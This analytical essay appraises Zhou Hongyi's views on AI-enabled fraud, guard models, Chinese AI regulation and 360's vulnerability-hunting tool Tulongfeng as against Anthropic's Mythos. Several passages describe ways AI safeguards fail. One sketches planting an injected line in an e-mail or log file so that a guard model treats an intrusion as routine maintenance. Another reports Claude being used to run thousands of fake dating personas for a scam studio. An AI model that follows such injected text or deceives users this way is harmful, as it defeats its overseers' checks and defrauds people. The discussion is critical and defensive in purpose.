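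The true number of AI frauds is almost certainly higher than 300. Police can count a case only if someone reports it, they solve it and they recognise the fake. Gao quotes a lawyer who handled a case where a man had withdrawn several million yuan in criminal proceeds, but hardly any victims had come forward. The average face-swap case on the ministry's list involved about 1.7 million yuan, compared with 20,000 yuan per victim in the court's voice-cloning case, which suggests that small frauds are largely missing from it. The list also covers only face-swapping, so it would leave out frauds that used only a cloned voice or AI-written messages.

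It may also miss crimes that support fraud without deceiving a victim directly. Xinhua's *揭秘“AI换脸”诈骗黑色产业链* (2026) describes how police in Jiaozhou, Shandong province, broke up a gang that bought names, identity numbers and photographs for 5 to 10 yuan per person. The gang used AI to make the people in the photographs blink and turn their heads, then fed the videos to social networks' identity checks in place of live camera footage. Police arrested 14 people and seized more than 50,000 such videos. The gang had sold over 80,000 accounts, which the buyers used to advertise gambling and pornography sites. Police treated the case as a theft of personal information. Most of the suspects were about 20 years old and unemployed, which is better evidence for Zhou's claim that AI makes crime easy than anything he has cited on fraud.

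AI's share is larger in American figures. The FBI's complaint centre counted AI-related cases separately for the first time in its report for 2025. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* lists 22,364 AI-related complaints out of a total of 1,008,597, and $893 million in losses out of $20.877 billion. AI-related cases made up about 2.2 per cent of complaints and 4.3 per cent of losses. Their average loss was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

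These shares do not show that AI fraud is twenty times as common in America as in China, because the FBI counts complaints, which are far more numerous than solved cases, and includes any use of AI that people report. Some victims may blame AI wrongly, but many more probably never notice it, and the FBI says its count may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, or about 70 per cent, so scammers posing as relatives or bosses can account for only a minority of the losses.

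The count probably falls furthest short for phishing. Phishing and spoofing (disguising a message's origin) were together the most common complaint to the FBI in 2025, with 191,561 cases, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Bad grammar used to give many of these messages away, and AI removes it. Kent State University's *Artificial Intelligence Scams* says that a scammer can also have AI search the internet for details about a victim and write an e-mail that seems to come from someone the victim knows. This is the "more targeted" deception that Zhou predicted, but in text. Victims usually cannot tell whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

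AI can also keep up a conversation for weeks. Gao recounts how Anthropic discovered a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and told users that everyone on them was real. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude ran more than 4,700 invented characters that talked to at least 25,000 people, who had to buy tokens to continue. The studio employed people part-time for tasks the AI could not manage, such as video calls.

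Zhou argues that a mediocre hacker agent can beat an expert because its owner can copy it. This argument may apply better to this kind of fraud than to hacking, because a software company can fix a flaw for all its users at once, while warning one target of a romance scam doesn't protect the next. Zhou does not seem to have made this argument about fraud.

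## What does he ask of companies and regulators, and whom would it serve?

Nearly all of Zhou's advice to companies follows from his belief that only AI can counter AI, which he sums up as "using models to govern models". In 2023 he proposed using a small model to screen a large one's inputs and outputs. In March 2025, according to Global Times, he wanted security AI to protect the model, the internal documents it draws on and the agents built on it. In the March 2026 interview with 马, he recommended agents that search the software of important institutions day and night for flaws, back doors and weak passwords such as "12345". By September he was also recommending controls that let people audit an agent, intervene in its work and block it.

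### How would models govern models?

The small model in the 2023 scheme has to check answers as well as requests because, in tricks like the grandmother loophole, the request looks harmless and only the answer is recognizably harmful. Other companies use a similar method. In June 2026, after the US government restricted two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company added a classifier, a program that sorts text into permitted and forbidden, to block attempts to write exploits, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*. But such safeguards can fail. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' existing safeguards before imposing the restriction (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*).

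Zhou wanted the small screening model in his version to contain no knowledge of crime, which presumably keeps anyone from extracting it. But without that knowledge, the model may not recognise instructions for making explosives when a user asks for them one harmless-looking step at a time.

Even an accurate model for sorting security alarms makes many mistakes when real attacks are rare. Zhou wanted 360's model to pass 99 per cent accuracy before anyone used it, up from the 97 per cent he claimed in 2023, according to Ma's report of that year's conference. Suppose a company receives 100,000 alarms, of which 100 are real, and the model is right 97 per cent of the time about both real and false alarms. It finds 97 attacks, misses 3 and flags 2,997 false alarms as real. Analysts then have about 3,100 alarms to read instead of 100,000, though only one in 32 is real. At 99 per cent, the model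 misses one attack and flags 999 false alarms, each of which would cause a needless interruption if the company let the model act without an analyst.

An attacker can also deceive the guard, because it has to read text that attackers write. Zhou himself listed prompt injection among the dangers of large models in May 2025, according to *2025上合组织论坛:周鸿祎提出“以模制模”应对AI安全挑战* (古, 2025). In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. A guard built on a large model has the same weakness. An intruder could plant a line in an e-mail or a log file telling the guard to treat everything that follows as routine maintenance. If the guard and the model it protects were trained similarly, one trick may fool both.

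Some of the problems Zhou describes have simpler solutions. For example, ordinary software can keep confidential papers from the wrong employee by checking access rights before the papers reach the model. The software applies the same rule every time, while a guard that reads the finished answer has to infer what is confidential.

Zhou told reporters in June 2026 that putting open-ended reasoning agents into a company's internal network was highly dangerous, because nobody can foresee which tools they will choose or how they will use them. According to Wang, 360 had decided against connecting one popular agent to its own office platform, partly for this reason and partly because such agents can run up enormous computing bills. Zhou thinks companies are more likely to choose agents that follow a set workflow with fixed tools and permissions.

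This is sensible, but it is in tension with Yitianzhen, the automated defence system he launched alongside Tulongfeng. Caijing describes Yitianzhen as planning its own tasks, assessing alarms and responding to them. A system that can stop an intruder can probably also stop a production line by mistake. The controls Zhou asks for are meant to prevent that, but he hasn't said when a person must approve an action. Requiring approval for every step would lose the speed that justified buying the system. A company could let it take easily reversed actions without approval, such as disconnecting one laptop, but require approval before it shuts down a factory.

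Security AI can also introduce new vulnerabilities. In March 2026 somebody obtained a private key belonging to 360's AI assistant, Security Claw. A server uses such a key to prove its identity, so anyone holding this one could have impersonated the assistant's servers, read users' conversations or perhaps sent them malicious updates. DomainTools' *Exposure of TLS Private Key for Myclaw 360* (2026) confirmed that the key was genuine and found that 360 had issued a replacement certificate within four days of the original's start date. It did not establish whether anybody had misused the key. Earlier public discussion claimed that 360 had left the key in the installer that users download, which would be an elementary error unrelated to AI.

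### What does he ask of regulators?

In 2024 Zhou asked the state for security standards and evaluations for large models, which would put more demands on developers. But in March 2025 he asked regulators to tolerate minor errors and give companies time to correct them, so that more firms could repeat DeepSeek's success.

By May 2025, 古 reports, Zhou wanted uniform technical standards combined with something like the "safe harbour" of early internet law, which generally protects a website from liability for what its users post if it removes unlawful material when told. The comparison is imperfect because an AI company builds the system that makes the error, whereas a website hosts other people's words. Removing a false sentence may put things right, but removal can't undo a payment that an agent has already sent. Zhou said the leniency should cover only ordinary mistakes that arise from the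 technology, and that basic security requirements should still hold, but he didn't say which mistakes count as ordinary.

Two of his other requests would help 360 more directly. In March 2025 he called for policies to support leading companies that offer "security plus AI". In March 2026 he recommended support for companies with both security and AI capabilities, so that they could develop security agents for critical infrastructure and industrial networks, according to Ma (2026), in *Framework for AI expansion mooted*. 360 closely fits both descriptions. Smaller businesses would gain more from the public platforms he also proposed that month, where they could build agents cheaply.

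### What did China enact?

Chinese regulators had acted on several of these subjects before Zhou raised them. The Provisions on Deep Synthesis took effect in January 2023, a month before his first widely reported warning about ChatGPT. They require services that edit faces or voices to tell users to get consent from the person being imitated. The Interim Measures on generative AI of August 2023 require a security assessment of services open to the public that could influence opinion. A few days before the March 2024 meetings where Zhou asked for standards and evaluations, China's cybersecurity standards committee published a detailed set. Under these standards, a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions meant to be refused and no more than 5 per cent of those meant to be answered.

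The closest match to Zhou's advice came later, in amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026. They commit the state to supporting the use of AI to improve network security. Zhou had been urging something similar since 2024, but so had much of the industry, and there is no evidence that he caused the amendments.

Labelling is not among Zhou's main proposals, which concern the security of models and networks. The labelling rules that took effect on 1 September 2025 require AI services to put a visible or audible notice on content that could mislead people, and a hidden marker in the file's data. Online platforms must look for the marker and warn users about content that appears to be synthetic. Labels help honest users and platforms more than potential fraud victims, since a criminal can remove a label or use software that doesn't add one, and a live video call may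 not pass through a platform that checks.

Zhou says little about the measures that matter most against fraud. The Hong Kong fraud might have failed if the firm had required a call to headquarters, a second approver or a day's delay before any large payment to a new account. A guard model could catch some phishing e-mails, and a search for weak passwords would make some accounts harder to steal, but neither would verify a caller's identity. China's Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law of 2022 requires banks, phone companies and internet services to verify their customers' identities and watch for suspicious activity. These are mostly jobs for banks and phone companies, and 360 is neither, which may be why Zhou says so little about them.

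### Does China need its own Mythos?

Zhou's largest request, in June 2026, was for a Chinese equivalent of Mythos. He argued that China should find and repair its own flaws before others find them, and that it needed a deterrent. Nuclear powers had avoided nuclear war because each could hurt the other, he said, and the same was true in cybersecurity. Shen translates what he wanted as a "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability".

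Both arguments depend on his account of American policy, which is partly right. He said the United States had been astute to create Project Glasswing, which gave more than 40 organisations early access to Mythos. He also said that excluding China let Americans scan Chinese systems with a tool the Chinese could not even look at. He is right that China was excluded. Anthropic already barred users in China and, since September 2025, majority-Chinese-owned companies anywhere. But Anthropic, not the US government, set up Glasswing, and the government was still arranging access for its own agencies in April, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Anthropic said it wanted defenders to secure the most important systems before similar models became widely available.

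Some of those repairs also help China. When Mythos finds a flaw in the Linux kernel or FFmpeg, Chinese users can install the same update as everyone else. Zhou's defensive argument is strongest for software used mainly in China, which gets no such benefit.

He also cited the restriction on Fable 5, which he called a "civilian, neutered version of Mythos", as proof that Washington wanted an "absolute monopoly", according to The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*. The order was broad. It covered all foreign nationals, including those of allied countries, and Anthropic took both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*). But the Commerce Department lifted it on 30 June, six days after his speech, following a security review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5,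 Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). A government determined to keep a monopoly would be unlikely to have lifted the order so soon. Concern about weak safeguards better explains both why the order was imposed and why it was lifted, though Zhou could not have known when he spoke that it would be lifted.

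The nuclear comparison has deeper problems. A country can display a missile without losing it, but if it reveals a software flaw to prove its strength, the other side can repair the flaw. Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked, which is often hard online, and the threat of it does little to deter criminals, who have no national networks to protect. The two arguments also conflict. Government offices in both countries use Windows, so if China kept a Windows flaw secret as a weapon, it would leave its own computers open to anyone else who found it.

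A deterrent also needs the power to attack. In July 2025 Zhou said that 360 would not build attacking agents. Eleven months later he described AI that finds vulnerabilities as a national strategic asset, useful for both defending critical infrastructure and gaining an offensive advantage, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Tulongfeng already does some of what an attacker does. CBINEWS's *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026) explains that its agents pick out the riskiest parts of a program, trace how data moves through its files, write exploit code, and run that code in an isolated copy to confirm each flaw. Security researchers do this routinely, and it doesn't make Tulongfeng a hacker agent, but the step from testing to attacking is short.

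Zhou could keep his promise if 360 only found flaws and left any attacks to the state. Chinese law makes that division of labour easy. Companies and researchers must report vulnerabilities to the authorities before publishing them, according to it-daily's *Do the Chinese now have their own Claude Mythos?*. The article summarises an analysis by Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese cybersecurity at ETH Zurich. He thinks the work of China's best security researchers therefore reaches the intelligence services. Zhou has not explained this himself, and a promise about what 360 builds would not limit what others do with the flaws it finds.

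### Is Tulongfeng as good as Mythos?

Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a "Chinese Mythos"* (2026) describes Zhou's June speech as a pitch for his own company's solution. 雷峰网's *360发布“中国版Mythos”图龙锋* carries Caijing's publicity text almost word for word under a writer's byline. The repetition of the same claims across several outlets is therefore not independent confirmation.

Reports differ on how Zhou and 360 compared Tulongfeng with Mythos. According to Caijing, Zhou said that the two had the same capability, and CBINEWS adds that he thought Tulongfeng was better in some respects. *Chinese cybersecurity vendor Qihoo 360 claims it's built an AI bug-finder* (2026) quotes a headline according to which 360 claimed that Tulongfeng was simply better. But in The News International's *New AI weapon* (2026), Zhou concedes that it may not match Mythos in raw power and could rival it only in combination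 with 360's other technology.

Zhou's explanation makes the versions easier to reconcile. He said that Chinese models were still 20 to 30 per cent behind in basic ability, and that 360 made up the difference by organising many agents around them and using its databases of known flaws and its experts' methods. He compared Mythos to a genius hacker and Tulongfeng to a professional team. A weaker model with better tools could well find as many flaws as a stronger one working alone. But he didn't say what the 20 to 30 per cent measures, and The Decoder notes that no independent tests exist to check the result. Tang Jie, founder of Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, estimated around the same time that a Chinese model of Mythos's class would arrive before the first quarter of 2027, which suggests he did not think one existed yet.

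In the spring, 360 claimed to have found about 1,000 flaws. In June it claimed 3,432, of which Chinese regulators had confirmed 105, or 3 per cent. By September it claimed more than 10,000. An authority that the financial site CNFOL does not name had verified 212 of them, or about 2 per cent. The claimed total had roughly tripled in ten weeks, while the confirmed number had only doubled.

The other flaws may still be real despite the low percentage, since confirmation takes time. Anthropic has a similar gap. It had claimed thousands of flaws while public records credited it with only a few dozen, according to It-daily. But Anthropic has better outside support, since Mozilla said that Mythos had helped it find more than 270 flaws in Firefox. Zhou says that Microsoft has acknowledged three of 360's discoveries in Windows and Office. Microsoft credits researchers from Taiwan and South Korea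 with finding one Windows flaw that 360 had claimed earlier. This doesn't prove that 360's claim was false, since separate teams sometimes find the same flaw, but it is a reason to check 360's other claims.

Benincasa's April study is the nearest thing to an independent assessment, but it covers the system 360 had before it launched Tulongfeng. He found that system's abilities notable but below those that Anthropic describes for Mythos. He thought a fairer comparison was Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up parts of the search for flaws but doesn't run the whole search on its own. 360 did not immediately respond to reporters' questions about the study, according to Insurance Journal.

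### Who would benefit?

360 would benefit first, and then its partners. At the launch, Zhou announced an alliance of about 20 Chinese firms, including the operating-system makers Kylin and UnionTech, the chip designers Phytium and Hygon, and the database company Dameng. These firms and the operators of critical infrastructure get access to Tulongfeng and Yitianzhen first. This is a reasonable place to start because the alliance's members make the Chinese software and hardware that Glasswing is least likely to protect.

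Zhou criticised Washington for letting a chosen group use Mythos first, but his own alliance works in much the same way, and companies outside it have to wait for 360's tool. Chen, Zhao and Yu (2026) warned in *第一时间解读:360公司推出针对Claude Mythos的回应性产品,引发在华企业非对称AI风险*, written for the research firm Gartner, that other companies in China faced a "double exclusion" from both the American tool and the Chinese one. They advised those companies to repair flaws faster, keep checking which of their systems attackers could reach, and isolate their local networks, none of which requires buying anything from 360.

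Zhou's commercial interest does not make his warning false. In 2018, eight years before Tulongfeng, he said that whoever mastered the automated discovery of flaws would have the advantage in both attack and defence. Outsiders with nothing to sell in China also expect the technology to spread. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told reporters that Tulongfeng might not be as good as Mythos but showed that "these things are going to come out anyway". Zhou also makes some points that a pure salesman would leave out, such as that Chinese models are behind and that no tool will ever find every flaw. He uses the second point, however, to explain why customers also need Yitianzhen.

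Zhou's commercial interest matters more when judging his proposed remedy than when judging his warning. A company can accept that AI has made hacking cheaper and still ask whether it needs 360's agents or just faster updates and stricter access rights. 360 could answer part of that question by letting an outside laboratory test Tulongfeng and its competitors on the same software, containing flaws the laboratory already knows about. Given the 2015 antivirus dispute, the laboratory would have to check that it was testing the version customers get.
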